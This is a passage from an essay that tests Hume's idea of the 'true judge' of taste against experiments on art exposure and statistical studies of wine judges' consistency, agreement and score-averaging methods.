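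A classroom experiment gives better evidence. Over 21 lectures, Cutting showed another class the pictures from 51 of the pairs, one at a time, for about two seconds each and without comment. The less common picture in each pair appeared four times and the more common one once. Afterwards, 116 students chose the more common picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the earlier class. The quality of the pictures can't explain the difference, because the pictures were the same. If a few seconds of exposure can shift people's preferences this much, a century of exposure through posters and textbooks might shift them much more.

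Cutting concludes that exposure alone explains his results, but his evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. He concedes that quality could also contribute, but prefers a single explanation. Because both pictures in a pair were by the same painter, and usually a famous one, they probably differed little in quality. Comparing one Monet with another provides little evidence about whether familiarity could make Ogilby seem as good as Milton.

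Cutting also asked whether Caillebotte had exceptional taste or, in Hume's terms, was a true judge. The students preferred his pictures to the matched ones 47.5% of the time, so Cutting saw no sign that he had exceptional taste. But collectors or museums had also approved of most of the matched pictures. And the students' votes can count against a collector's taste only if the students are good judges themselves, which would also have to be established.

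*How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with two painters whose reputations are much further apart. John Everett Millais was a respected English Pre-Raphaelite, and Thomas Kinkade was an American whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". Over 100 students took part, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* One group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times during their classes, while a control group saw none. The students then rated how much they liked each painting.

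Exposure made the students like Kinkade's paintings less, but not Millais's. (In the university's announcement, one of the researchers says the students liked Millais more, but in their joint summary the researchers claim only that his paintings didn't show the same fall.) The fall for Kinkade is the important result, because if familiarity were all that mattered, exposure should have made the students like his paintings more too.

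Familiarity might still explain it. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* reports a 2017 analysis of 268 curves, which found that liking rises with exposure up to a point and then declines, and Kinkade's paintings may have reached that point sooner. Hume could accept this, because he said much the same about florid writing, and losing its appeal quickly may be part of what makes a painting worse. But Kinkade and Millais differ in many ways besides quality, and an experiment comparing only two painters can't show which of those differences mattered.

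The experiment does give critics some support that doesn't come from other critics. Critics had already condemned Kinkade, and the students moved closer to that view after seeing his paintings a few more times. A similar experiment could test individual judges. Each judge would give a verdict on a set of unfamiliar paintings, and members of the public would then see the paintings many times. The best judges would be those whose verdicts predicted which paintings people came to like more and which they got tired of. Experimenters could run this test on new paintings without waiting the two centuries that Windsor allows for Kinkade to be forgotten.

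Researchers could easily spoil this test, however, by removing every painting that improves with exposure from the "bad" group, which would make it much easier to find that bad paintings don't improve. Meskin and colleagues considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan in follow-up experiments but dropped him because his work grew on them, which by their own criterion meant that it wasn't bad.

### Why anyone should care what the judges enjoy

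Suppose someone did identify the true judges, and a man who loves thrillers and finds Henry James dull learns that they prefer James. He already has books he enjoys, and the judges' enjoyment isn't his, so it's not obvious why their verdict should matter to him. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this the "real problem" with Hume's standard.

*Reading Hume's 'Of the standard of taste'* (Kwok, 2014) presents Levinson's answer, which starts from acknowledged masterworks. Levinson takes the value of art to be its capacity to give experiences worth having for their own sake. He argues that people who can fully appreciate the masterworks have shown that they respond to this value, so they are the best available "barometers" of the value of other works. If they prefer James to thrillers, the thriller reader has some reason to think that he is missing a better experience than the ones he has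 now.

Kwok objects that the better experience may not be worth the trouble. Learning to enjoy James takes effort and leisure, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the reader's education and temperament, so there may be no general answer. Kwok also thinks Levinson has mistaken Hume's subject. Hume's critics are trying to judge beauty correctly, and they may get more pleasure from a lesser work that suits them.

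Hume himself mentions another drawback, that a very delicate palate can be "a great inconvenience both to a man himself and to his friends". He insists that a delicate taste in the arts is always desirable, but also says that greatly inferior work pains people who are used to the best. The reader who learns to love James may therefore stop enjoying his thrillers. Levinson's argument gives him a reason to try a few chapters of James, but a much weaker reason to remake his taste.

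Noël Carroll takes the more radical view that the ideal critic is redundant. This has some appeal, because if lasting works reveal which qualities please people, readers could presumably look for those qualities themselves. Windsor's account suggests that somebody still has to judge the work as a whole, because rules settle only single points, such as the disciple's oversized hand, and a list of masterpieces can't be used to measure a work that isn't on it. If so, people need critics most for new works, where it also takes longest to find out whether the critics were right.

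### Being shown a beauty

Most people have to choose their critics without being experts themselves. Hume thinks that many people with only a faint sense of beauty can still relish a fine stroke when someone points it out. Kwok describes how this could help them recognise a good critic. The novice tries to see the work as the critic sees it and compares that with their own first response. If the critic's way of seeing it proves better, the novice accepts that the critic judged better in this case. A critic who often succeeds in this way earns a reputation as a better judge.

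This is close to how people learn to trust a friend's recommendations, and it requires no credentials. But an eloquent salesman can also make people like things, so the novice needs some way to tell whether the critic has shown them a real beauty or just persuaded them to like the work.

Anyone can check some of what a critic points out. If a critic tells a novice that the last scene of a play echoes the first, the novice can go back and look for the echo. Finding it doesn't settle whether it makes the play better. If the novice's pleasure in the echo fades as soon as the critic leaves, it probably came from the critic's enthusiasm. It's a better sign if the novice later notices a similar echo in another play, without help, and enjoys that too.

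An experiment could separate these possibilities. A critic who explains a painting may also lead people to look at it several times, and Cutting's results suggest that repeated viewing alone could make them like it more. So one group of novices would hear the critic explain a painting, and a second group would look at it just as many times without hearing him. A third group would hear him praise a painting that he privately thinks is poor. If the third group came to like its painting as much as the first group did, and for as long, the critic's ability to persuade people would not be evidence that the paintings he praises are good.

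Even a lasting change of taste may only be the result of persuasion. The teacher of the invented judges Ada and Bruno pointed them to oak that was in the wine, and they went on preferring it, yet Ada had become a worse judge. A second teacher who prized something else might have helped. Suppose many people took both courses, half in one order and half in the other. If both groups mostly ended up preferring the same wines, that would be some evidence that the preference came from the wines and not from the last teacher. This is roughly the benefit Hume expects from comparison.

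On Windsor's reading of Hume, people without enough delicacy will never feel that a stroke is fine, however often someone points it out. So novices who see nothing in what the critic points out can't tell from their own experience whether they lack delicacy or there is nothing there to feel. But even they can check whether the critic gives the same verdict twice on the same thing. That takes no taste, and competition organisers can screen wine judges in the same way.

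## Whether wine judges repeat their own scores

The California State Fair used Hodgson's replicate test to screen its wine judges from 2005 to 2008. Each year, 65 to 70 judges worked in panels of four, and each judge received four triplets. A triplet was three glasses from the same bottle, hidden in one flight (the set of wines a panel tastes in one go). Pucilowski, the fair's chief judge for 26 years, describes the arrangements in *Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years* (2019). Volunteers served the three glasses in random order, and never in the first flight of the day. The judges knew their consistency was being tested, but not how.

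The fair took two scores for each wine. Judges first tasted in silence and gave their scores to a clerk, then discussed the wines and could change their scores. Pucilowski encouraged changes, telling judges that a "silver plus" meant they would move up to gold as soon as anyone else on the panel gave a gold, with no questions asked. Hodgson therefore used only the first scores.

One judge in ten kept all three glasses from the same bottle within one medal group. Another 10% gave the same bottle scores ranging from bronze to gold, or even further apart. Most judges fell somewhere between. Judges gave all three glasses an identical score about 18% of the time, mostly for wines they had rejected. Pucilowski says that in all the years of testing, no judge gave identical scores within each of the four triplets.

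Ashton's 2012 review describes the 18% as the share of cases in which a judge awarded the same medal three times, but Hodgson's paper describes it as the share in which the scores were identical. Each medal covers several scores, so a judge who gives a silver minus, a silver and a silver plus has awarded the same medal three times without repeating a score. The share of cases with the same medal must therefore be at least 18%, and it's probably a good deal higher.

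The scale may also explain some of the consistency about rejected wines. Medals at the fair came with pluses and minuses, but rejections did not, so two rejections were more likely to match exactly than two silvers. Another explanation is that many bad wines have a recognisable fault, such as a smell of vinegar or burnt rubber, which is more definite than anything that separates a silver from a gold. A judge who notices such a fault once will probably notice it again.

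Hodgson also examined whole panels with analysis of variance, a method that divides the variation in scores into parts due to the wines, the judges and chance. In 30 of 65 panels, the wine was the only significant factor, as a competition intends. In the rest, either another factor, such as who was judging, made a significant difference, or the wines' effect was too weak to detect.

Panels could contradict themselves as badly as individuals did. Pucilowski recalls a panel that gave the first glass of a Chardonnay a double gold, while the same judges' scores for the other two glasses averaged a silver minus and a bronze plus. Four judges making independent errors would rarely all be wrong in the same direction, so something probably influenced the whole panel, perhaps the wine they had tasted just before or a persuasive colleague in the discussion. The fair's rule for such cases allowed only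 one of the three glasses to win a medal, which decided the award without establishing which verdict was right.

### One judge's scores

In 2006, the judge labeled J1 in Hodgson's paper scored the three glasses from one bottle 80, 90 and 96. The fair's scale ran from 80 to 100, so J1 gave the same wine both the lowest possible score and one near the top.

A standard deviation shows how far a set of scores typically strays from its average. J1's three scores average 88.7, and they lie 8.7 below, 1.3 above and 7.3 above it. Squaring these distances, adding the squares and dividing by two (one less than the number of scores) gives a variance of 65.3. Its square root, 8.1, is the standard deviation for this bottle. A judge's pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average variance across all four of that judge's triplets. It was about 4.7 for J1, and the average for all judges was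 3.6.

J1 was less consistent than the average judge, almost entirely because of one bottle. If J1 had been perfectly consistent on the other three, the pooled figure would still have been 4.0. The actual figure of 4.7 implies that the variances for those three bottles averaged about 7.7, equivalent to a standard deviation of 2.8, so J1 was more consistent on them than the average judge.

Even the average standard deviation of 3.6 is large on a scale that spans only 20 points. If errors follow a bell curve, a judge with that standard deviation will score two glasses from the same bottle about four points apart on average. With three glasses, the highest and lowest scores will typically differ by about six points.

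### Other tasters and other professions

*Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008) tested 571 people who had taken an advanced tasting course at the Australian Wine Research Institute over 15 years. Three quarters were winemakers, and most of the others were wine traders or researchers. They scored wines out of 20 for overall quality, without knowing which ones were served twice. UC Davis reported that most tasters in this study gave different wines widely different scores.

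The correlation between a taster's first and second scores averaged 0.45 for red wines and 0.35 for whites. Two thirds of the tasters had a statistically significant correlation for reds, but only half did for whites. Yet Gawel and Godden found most tasters consistent when they measured the difference between the two scores instead. Both findings can be true. For example, someone who scores three wines 16, 16.5 and 17, and later 17, 16.5 and 16, has changed no score by more than a point but has reversed the ranking, which makes the correlation −1. Such a taster may be reliable enough for a buyer who wants to avoid bad bottles, but not for a competition that has to pick a winner.

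Gawel and Godden suggest that the tasters scored reds more consistently because they used depth of colour as a sign of quality. If so, their consistency is partly misleading, because a wine's colour stays the same from one glass to the next, and a taster who relies on it will repeat their scores whether or not it's a good guide to quality.

In Ashton's review, the average repeat consistency of wine judges is 0.50, compared with 0.70 for clinical psychologists and 0.91 for meteorologists. The meteorologists' lead isn't surprising, since they find out the next day whether it rained and can correct their habits. Wine judges have no such outcome to check their scores against. A forecaster who looks at the same readings twice also sees the same numbers, but a taster's second glass of a wine follows a different wine than the first glass did. Some of the gap between the professions therefore probably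 comes from the task rather than the people.

### How inconsistency limits accuracy

A judge who can't repeat their scores can't be very accurate, and the upper limit on their accuracy can be calculated. If each score is the judge's settled opinion of the wine plus a new random error at each tasting, repeat consistency is the share of the variance in scores that comes from settled opinion. At a consistency of 0.50, half of the variance is error.

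The random half can't correlate with anything. So even if the judge's settled opinions matched some standard of quality perfectly, errors would blur the match. The correlation between a score and the opinion behind it equals the standard deviation of the opinions divided by that of the scores. Since a standard deviation is the square root of a variance, this gives:

highest possible correlation with any standard = √(repeat consistency)

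If a judge's repeat consistency is 0.50, the judge's scores can have a correlation of at most about 0.71 with an error-free measure. The limit on agreement between two such judges is lower, about 0.5, because both sets of scores contain errors.

| Who is judging | Repeat consistency | Highest possible correlation with any standard |
|---|---|---|
| Meteorologists (Ashton) | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Clinical psychologists (Ashton) | 0.70 | 0.84 |
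| Wine judges (Ashton) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Tasters scoring red wine (Gawel and Godden) | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Tasters scoring white wine (Gawel and Godden) | 0.35 | 0.59 |

This limit on a judge's accuracy holds for any standard, whether it's the joint verdict of Hume's true judges or what the public will enjoy in ten years. Researchers can therefore calculate it without knowing which wines are good, which makes it unusually useful in a field with no known correct answers. The limit applies to single scores, and averaging several scores can raise it.

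A judge's scores can correlate with true quality far less than the limit allows. The invented judge Bruno repeated every score exactly, which puts his limit at 1, but his scores correlated with true quality at 0 before the course and at −1 after it. The real wine judges' correlations may likewise be well below 0.71. These figures show that a single score from a typical judge is a weak reason to prefer one good wine to another, but wine judging may still have value, since a limit of 0.71 leaves room for a good deal of skill.

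### Tired palates and similar wines

The obvious defence of the judges is that they were tasting far too many wines. Hodgson put the load at about 150 a day, which in a six-hour day would leave less than two and a half minutes for each, including discussion. Pucilowski gives lower figures, about 100 in his guide and an average of about 75 in the outline of a conference talk from the same year (Pucilowski, 2019). Even 75 is well above the number now recommended by the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV), an intergovernmental body whose rules many competitions follow. Its 2025 guidelines normally allow a juror 45 wines a day, in three sessions of about 15 with breaks between them, preferably in the morning. The fair's judges were also under pressure to keep up, since in his guide Pucilowski warns slow ones that he will come over and ask them to speed up.

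Still, there is less direct evidence about fatigue than one would expect. Harsányi, Illyésné Molnár and Zarándné Vámosi (2025), in *A borversenybírálatok statisztikai elemzése*, a Hungarian study of a competition's scores over two years, found that the time of day made no significant difference to results. They also call the jurors fairly consistent. However, fatigue might make judges more erratic without changing their average scores. Hiding the same wine in both a morning and an afternoon flight could detect that. A better test would give the same judges hidden triplets on a day with 30 wines and on a day with 150.

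A wine's position in the flight may also affect its score. In the undated article *Wine Quality Scores*, Gawel says that tasters find it hard to judge a wine independently of those around it. A good wine is rated slightly higher among poor ones, and a subtle wine is rated lower among big tannic reds, especially once palates are tired. Gawel thinks a change of criteria matters even more. Judges might praise a wine as a typical Cabernet in one tasting, then mark it down for acidity in another where they are comparing it with full-bodied reds in general.

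A change of criteria is a poor explanation of J1's scores, because all three glasses were in the same flight and J1 was judging them as the same kind of wine. It better explains why a wine does well at one competition and badly at the next. The three glasses did differ in which wines were next to them and how long they had stood open. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, lists carryover from the previous wine, fatigue, temperature and exposure to air among the possible reasons for identical wines getting different scores. These might well account for a few points, but it's harder to believe that they could account for the difference between an 80 and a 96.

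Similarity among the wines is a stronger excuse, at least for low correlations. If the wines in a flight are almost equally good, even small errors will change their order. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 3.6, the average at the fair. If the judge's settled opinions of the wines also have a standard deviation of 3.6, the repeat correlation will be 0.50. If the opinions are spread twice as widely, it will be 0.80, even though the judge's errors are the same size. Comparing wine judges with meteorologists is therefore a little unfair if the weather varies more than the wines do.

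This fits Hodgson's finding that judges were more consistent at the extremes, especially about wines they disliked. The same judges might look more consistent if the wines ranged from spoiled wine to first-growth Bordeaux. But wineries pay competitions to sort good wines into bronze, silver and gold, and the judges were least consistent at that. Similarity between wines also can't explain J1's differing scores, because a triplet is three glasses of the same wine, so any difference between the scores is error.

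Medal boundaries can make small errors look big. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, point out that a wine with 89 points may miss a medal that starts at 90, although the difference isn't statistically significant. A judge whose scores for the same wine differ by one point might therefore seem to contradict himself, so medal groups are a rough way to count inconsistent judges. Standard deviations are a fairer measure.

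Some organisers believe that better procedures solve the problem. *Does cultural background influence wine judging?*, in Meininger's, reports trials that Christian Wolf ran in 2019 at Mundus Vini, a large German competition. Wolf gave the same wines to tables of jurors grouped by sex, age or profession, and says that their scores were very close. The exception was that older jurors were much harsher on wine affected by Brettanomyces, a yeast that can give a farmyard smell. Wolf also says that wines that won gold at the spring tasting won gold again from a different jury in Copenhagen.

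That would contrast sharply with Hodgson's results, but the evidence is thin. Wolf had not published the data, and the magazine belongs to the company that runs the competition. The trials compared the scores of whole tables, so they can't show whether any single juror was consistent. The article concedes that individuals probably can't reproduce their exact results, but argues that what matters is whether the system does.

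Wolf credits the scoring sheet, a version of the OIV's, on which jurors mark each aspect of a wine separately instead of choosing a total. This could help if a juror's errors on different aspects are independent, because some would cancel out. But a juror's mood may raise or lower all the marks together. On the OIV's 2025 sheet for still wines, a clear wine of good colour that gets 8 out of 10 for each of the nine aspects of smell, taste and overall impression scores 82, below the silver threshold. If the juror feels slightly more generous and gives 9 each time, the wine scores 91, above the 89 needed for gold.

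### Whether organisers can find better judges

For the 26 judges Hodgson could compare from one year to another, the correlation between their consistency in the two years was −0.01. Judges who were consistent one year were no more likely than the others to be consistent the next, so a competition would probably gain little by testing its judges and keeping the most consistent.

Pucilowski gives a slightly different account of the eight to ten years of testing he remembers. No judge stayed in the top 15% year after year, so he concludes that there are no "Super Judges". But judges in the bottom 15% tended to stay there. He gives no figures for this, and a few memorably bad judges may have shaped his impression.

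The two accounts can be reconciled, because real differences between judges could exist and still hardly show up from one year to the next. With only 26 people, the correlation of −0.01 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.4. Each year's measure of a judge's consistency is also imprecise, because it is based on only four triplets. If errors follow a bell curve, a judge of average consistency would get a pooled standard deviation as high as J1's 4.7 roughly one year in ten.

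Luck could also explain why no judge stayed at the top. If consistency were pure chance, a judge would have about a 2% chance of making the top 15% two years running and about a 0.3% chance of doing it three times. But chance can't explain why the same judges kept finishing last, if they did. Screening may therefore help competitions remove the worst judges, even if it can't identify the best ones.

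Hodgson and Cao (2013), in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, turned the idea into a formal test. A judge passes by giving similar awards to identical wines, and an organiser sets the strictness by deciding how many neighbouring awards count as similar. Hodgson and Cao also calculate how likely a judge would be to pass by chance. A judge who gave no award, bronze, silver and gold at random, each a quarter of the time, would keep all three glasses of a triplet within two neighbouring awards 34% of the time, but would do this on all four triplets only 1.4% of the time. A judge who managed it on all four would almost certainly be doing more than guessing.

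When they applied their test to a major competition, few judges passed, and many who failed had vast experience in the wine trade. This is awkward for Hume, who expected practice to remove the danger of mistakes, though his defenders could blame the conditions. It's also awkward for organisers who choose judges by their careers. The OIV's rules recommend that most jurors be trained winemakers or have an equivalent education, and require all of them to have tasting skills, but the rules for choosing jurors don't include a test of whether they can repeat a score.

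Judges can also pass a repeatability test by cautiously giving nearly every wine the same medal. Someone who gives silver to nine wines out of ten, without tasting them, has a 28% chance of giving silver to all twelve glasses in four triplets. Pucilowski complains about judges who give only bronzes and silvers, so that they are never far from the rest of the panel, and he regards this as the way to spot a poor judge. Accreditation would have to check, as Gawel and Godden did, that judges also give different scores to different wines.

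Hidden triplets are also a nuisance to run, since they take up places in a flight and require extra pouring. The State Fair has since dropped its qualifying exam for judges. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) proposes a way to test judges using only the scores a competition already collects. For 54 judges who had rated 2,811 wines at a commercial competition, he calculated multiple correlations, which measure how well the other judges' ratings predict a given judge's ratings. Most judges' ratings were strongly related to their colleagues', but about 10% of the judges gave ratings that were indistinguishable from random numbers.

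That result is more encouraging than Hodgson's, but it measures whether judges agree with each other, not whether they repeat their own scores. A judge with steady but unusual taste would look random by this measure, because other judges' scores wouldn't predict theirs. A judge's ratings may also be indistinguishable from random ones without being random, especially if the judge tasted few wines. An organiser who dropped the bottom 10% on this evidence might lose an occasional independent judge along with some careless ones.

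It would be safer to assess tasters both by how closely they agree with the panel and by how well they repeat their own scores. The regional commission for Vinho Verde, a Portuguese wine, asked a group of mathematicians to improve the tasting scores at its laboratory. *Enhancing Wine Sensory Evaluation* (2026) describes the script they wrote, which checks how far each taster's scores are from the panel's median and how consistent those scores are from one test to another. A taster who often departs from the median but repeats their own scores is not guessing, though the script doesn't show whether that taster or the rest of the panel has the better palate.

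## Whether wine judges agree, and what averaging their scores achieves

Individual wine judges often fail to repeat their own scores. Competitions usually pool the scores of several judges, but Hodgson's study of 13 American competitions suggests that even these panels hardly agree with each other. A wine that won gold at one competition often won no award at another, and the average correlation between awards at two competitions was only 0.11.

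Robert Small, who chaired the Los Angeles County Fair's wine contest, told the Los Angeles Times that "the conclusion that everything is just chance is hogwash". He may be right, since the correlation of 0.11 isn't zero, but it means that the awards at one competition account for only about 1% of the variation in awards at another, which is too little to help a buyer. Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at UC Davis, wasn't surprised, and blamed the judges' lack of training in sensory perception. Training might well make judges agree more, but it could do so without making them any better, as the course that Ada and Bruno took shows.

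### How closely individual judges agree

Individual judges agree with their colleagues more closely than competitions agree with each other. In Ashton's review, the average correlation between two wine judges is 0.34. In Bodington's 2023 article, the average at the 2019 California State Fair was 0.50, and most pairs of judges fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Some of that agreement may come from reading the scoring form rather than tasting the wine. The fair's form lists each wine's grape, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar next to the space for the rating, so judges who all dislike sweet wines would agree to some extent even without tasting them.

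The most famous wine tasting, now known as the Judgment of Paris, produced less agreement. In 1976 Steven Spurrier, a British wine merchant, organised a blind tasting in Paris of ten white and ten red wines from France and California. Almost all the judges were French. They scored each wine out of 20, and the organisers added up the scores (Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero, 2020). Californian wines came first among both the whites and the reds, but the average correlation between two judges' scores was only about 0.31.

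Other estimates of agreement are higher. For the white wines, the correlations among the nine official judges and the two organisers listed in Bodington's *Wine Stars & Bars* (2025) average 0.44 and range from −0.21 to 1.00. The perfect correlation is suspicious, because two people tasting independently would hardly ever match so closely across ten wines. Bodington cites a report that the judges discussed the wines while scoring.

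The average hides a pattern in the same list. Five of the judges agreed very closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.82, but their correlations with two of the others, who agreed moderately with each other, averaged only 0.11. These may have been two schools of taste, or the five may just have been sitting close enough to talk, but ten wines are too few to tell.

### Why judges disagree

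Judges may disagree because the items are nearly the same, because the judges can't detect the differences, or because they detect them but have different ideas of what is good. Berg, Mascha and Capehart (2022), in *Judging Reliability at Wine and Water Competitions*, compare wine judges with experts who taste bottled water. The average correlation between two water judges was 0.24.

If judges disagree because the drinks differ only slightly, they should agree less about waters than about wines, since waters presumably differ much less in flavour. The State Fair's judges agreed about twice as closely as the water judges, which fits this explanation. The Paris judges agreed only slightly more than the water judges, but their task was also hard, since all the whites were Chardonnays that Spurrier had chosen because they were good. Bodington's "vinegar axiom" covers the opposite case, where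 the difference is large. It holds that even unskilled judges will agree with skilled ones that a glass of vinegar is the worst wine on the table.

The comparison with water can't settle the matter alone, because the water judges may also have been worse at detecting differences, or have agreed less about what good water tastes like. Having judges score the same items more than once can help separate these explanations. Judges with firm but different standards will repeat their own scores while disagreeing with each other, whereas judges who can't detect the differences will also fail to repeat their own scores. If they do fail, an experimenter can give the same items to other tasters. If those tasters can reliably tell the items apart, the first group was poor at detecting the differences, and if nobody can, the items are probably too similar.

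Ashton's averages allow a rough version of this test for wine. Suppose each score combines an opinion all the judges share, a lasting personal preference and random error. The correlation between two judges, 0.34, is then the fraction of the variance due to the shared opinion. A judge's correlation with their own earlier scores, 0.50, is the fraction due to the shared opinion and personal preference together. So personal preference accounts for about 16% of the variance and random error for 50%.

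These averages come from different studies with different wines, so the split is only approximate. But it suggests that most of the disagreement between wine judges comes from error rather than differences in taste. Without this error, two judges' settled opinions would correlate at about 0.68 (0.34 divided by 0.50), twice the correlation between their scores. This is fairly encouraging for Hume's account, which can accommodate the remaining differences as blameless or as the result of a fault in one of the judges. It is less encouraging for anyone who relies on a single judge's score, since that score still includes the error.

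### What averaging does

Averaging reduces random errors because if one judge accidentally scores a wine too high, another will probably score it too low. The more judges there are, the more completely these errors cancel. Personal preferences also cancel if they are unrelated across judges. The shared opinion remains in the average because every judge contributes it.

Let r be the correlation between two judges, so that r is the shared portion of a single judge's variance and 1 − r is everything else. Averaging the scores of k judges leaves the shared part at r and divides the rest by k. The shared portion of the variance in the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k). Multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910:

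reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The result is the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of k judges. With Ashton's figure of 0.34, panels of five have an expected correlation of 1.70 / 2.36, or 0.72. Reaching 0.90 takes 18 judges per panel, far more than any competition assigns to a wine.

| Whose verdicts | Average correlation between two | Reliability of an average of five | Number needed for 0.90 |
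|---|---|---|---|
| State Fair judges, 2019 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 9 |
| Wine judges in Ashton's review | 0.34 | 0.72 | 18 |
| Judgment of Paris | 0.31 | 0.69 | about 20 |
| Bottled water judges | 0.24 | 0.61 | 29 |
| Whole competitions, 2003 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 73 |

The first few extra judges help the most. Going from one judge to five raises the reliability in Ashton's case from 0.34 to 0.72, but another five raise it only to 0.84.

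*The preferences and prejudices of Australian wine critics* (2017) compares four critics who had all rated the same 258 wines. The correlation between two critics' scores averaged 0.435, and the reliability of the four together was 0.75, almost exactly what the formula gives. This match doesn't test the formula, because researchers calculate this kind of reliability from the same correlations, so the two figures were bound to agree.

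A better test is to have a panel taste the same wines again. Lawless and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of Wine Quality Using a Small-Panel Hedonic Scaling Method*, asked four panels to rate how much they liked 14 Sauvignon Blancs. In one panel, individual members' consistency between tastings averaged 0.53, while the consistency of the panel's average score was 0.90. By the formula, reaching 0.90 would take about eight such judges with identical tastes. UC Davis reports a similar but weaker effect in Gawel and Godden's study, where combining three tasters' scores improved consistency for red wines but less clearly for whites.

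The 0.90 measures how well a panel reproduces its own scores, which is easier than matching a new panel's. The same people bring the same preferences to both tastings, so an unusual fondness for grassy wines would count towards the panel's consistency, even though a new panel might not share it.

Hume asked for a joint verdict because good critics can differ without any of them being at fault. The experiments give another reason, probably a stronger one, because they show that a single critic's verdict contains so much error. Ashton's figure implies that one judge's scores should correlate at about 0.58 with the average of a very large panel of similar judges, the average of five judges at about 0.85, and the average of 18 at about 0.95. Someone who wants to know what qualified judges think of a wine would do much better to ask five of them than to look for the best one, especially as organisers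 have had so little success in finding that judge.

This argument supports joint verdicts in general, though, not just those of experts. If amateurs' scores correlated with each other at only 0.10, an average of 81 amateurs would be as reliable as an average of 18 experts. It would measure whatever the amateurs have in common, which may be a preference for sweeter wine. Hume still needs his five marks to explain why anyone should prefer what the experts have in common.

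### The errors that judges share

If every judge gives the first wine of the day two points too many, the average will be two points too high, however many judges there are. The Spearman–Brown formula can't be used to tell such a bias from good judgment, because everything the judges share counts as signal in it. A shared bias makes a panel look more reliable, because it raises the correlation between the judges' scores.

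The order of tasting is a likely source of shared bias. Bodington cites an experiment by Mantonakis and colleagues in which knowledgeable tasters were more prone than others to favour the wines they tasted first or last. In Paris, the judges scored each wine before moving on to the next, and nobody has disclosed the order, so its effect on the result is unknown. An organiser could pour the wines in a different order for each judge. The bias would then favour different wines for different judges, and averaging would remove most of it.

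Organisers can also create a shared bias. Judges have told Bodington that competition officials asked them to award more golds, to please the wineries and attract more entries. If every wine benefited equally, their ranking wouldn't change, but the medals would mean less.

Shared influences may also explain why panels agree so little with each other. If individual judges correlate at 0.34 to 0.50, the formula predicts that the average scores of two four-judge panels should correlate at 0.67 to 0.80. Medals are coarser than scores, which would lower this a little, but Hodgson found a correlation of only 0.11. For four-judge panels to correlate at 0.11, individual judges would have to correlate at only 0.03, and every study of individual judges has found far more agreement than that.

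Part of the gap may be due to the poor competitions that Joe Roberts complained about, and to wineries sending different bottles to different contests. But judges on the same panel also taste a wine from the same bottle, usually after the same other wine, and may hear the same colleague praise it. These shared conditions increase agreement within the panel but not with a panel in another city. If they are the main explanation, adding more judges to a panel will help much less than the formula suggests, and a winery would learn more from entering several competitions. But the 2003 figure implies that even the average result of five competitions would have a reliability of only 0.38.

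### Opposite tastes

Averaging can also remove differences in taste that are worth keeping. Suppose six judges score three wines on a 20-point scale. Three love oak and the other three love lean, sharp wines. All six are perfectly consistent and neither group is mistaken, so the difference is blameless.

| Wine | Each oak lover's score | Each of the others' scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily oaked | 18 | 10 | 14 |
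| Lean and sharp | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| In between | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The wine in between wins, although nobody loves it. If a gold medal requires 17 points, the panel awards none, though either group alone would have awarded one. Adding judges won't help, because the averages stay the same as long as the two groups are equal in size.

Whether this is a bad result depends on how the verdict will be used. Someone choosing one wine for a wedding should probably buy the one in between, but someone buying a bottle for themselves would do better with two lists. Hume's young man, likewise, shouldn't have to give up Ovid because older readers prefer Horace. Developers who train one AI model on the pooled preferences of many raters face the same choice.

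Taking the median, the middle score when all the scores are in order, doesn't solve the problem. With five oak lovers and four of the others, the medians are 18 for the oaked wine, 10 for the lean one and 15 for the one in between, so the larger group decides the result. An organiser can detect the problem by comparing the correlations within and between groups of judges, and this comparison reveals the two possible camps in Paris. But it requires keeping the individual scores, and buyers usually see only a medal.

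### Other ways to combine scores

Bodington lists seven flaws in adding up scores. One is that a judge who uses a wide range of scores has more influence than one who uses a narrow range. If one judge's scores run from 8 to 18 and another's from 14 to 16, the first will mostly decide the order, perhaps without having stronger opinions. Another is that judges whose scores look random get the same weight as the others. He mentions a standard statistical remedy, weighting each judge by the inverse of their error variance. J1, the State Fair judge with a standard deviation of 4.7, would then get about 0.6 times the weight of a judge with the average standard deviation of 3.6. But J1's figure depended mostly on one bottle, and weights set after four triplets would partly reflect luck.

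The OIV's cruder rule is to leave out any score more than seven points from the panel's average. This protects a wine from one judge's lapse, but it could also exclude the score of the only judge who noticed a real fault, like Sancho's kinsman who tasted the leather.

Bodington's main complaint is that a sum hides how much the judges disagreed. With nine judges and whole-number scores from 0 to 20, there are 794 billion possible sets of scores for each wine, and billions of them can produce the same total. Because the organisers know which set the judges actually gave, the number of possible sets matters less than what to do when two wines have similar totals but very different sets of scores.

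This happened with the white wines in Paris. Chateau Montelena, the Californian winner, and Meursault Charmes, the French runner-up, have the same total of 130.5 in the figures Bodington uses, though other sources give the French wine four points less. Nearly all the judges thought the Meursault was good, and its scores had a standard deviation of only 1.3. Montelena's scores had a standard deviation of 5, the highest of the ten wines.

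Bodington's solution is to use each judge's ranking of the wines. In the Plackett–Luce model, each wine has a probability of being a judge's first choice. The same probabilities, scaled up to add to one again, determine the second choice among the remaining wines, and so on down the list. A computer then finds the probabilities that make the judges' actual rankings most likely. For the Paris whites, the model gives the Meursault a 27% chance of being first choice and Montelena 24%, which reverses the famous result that put Montelena first.

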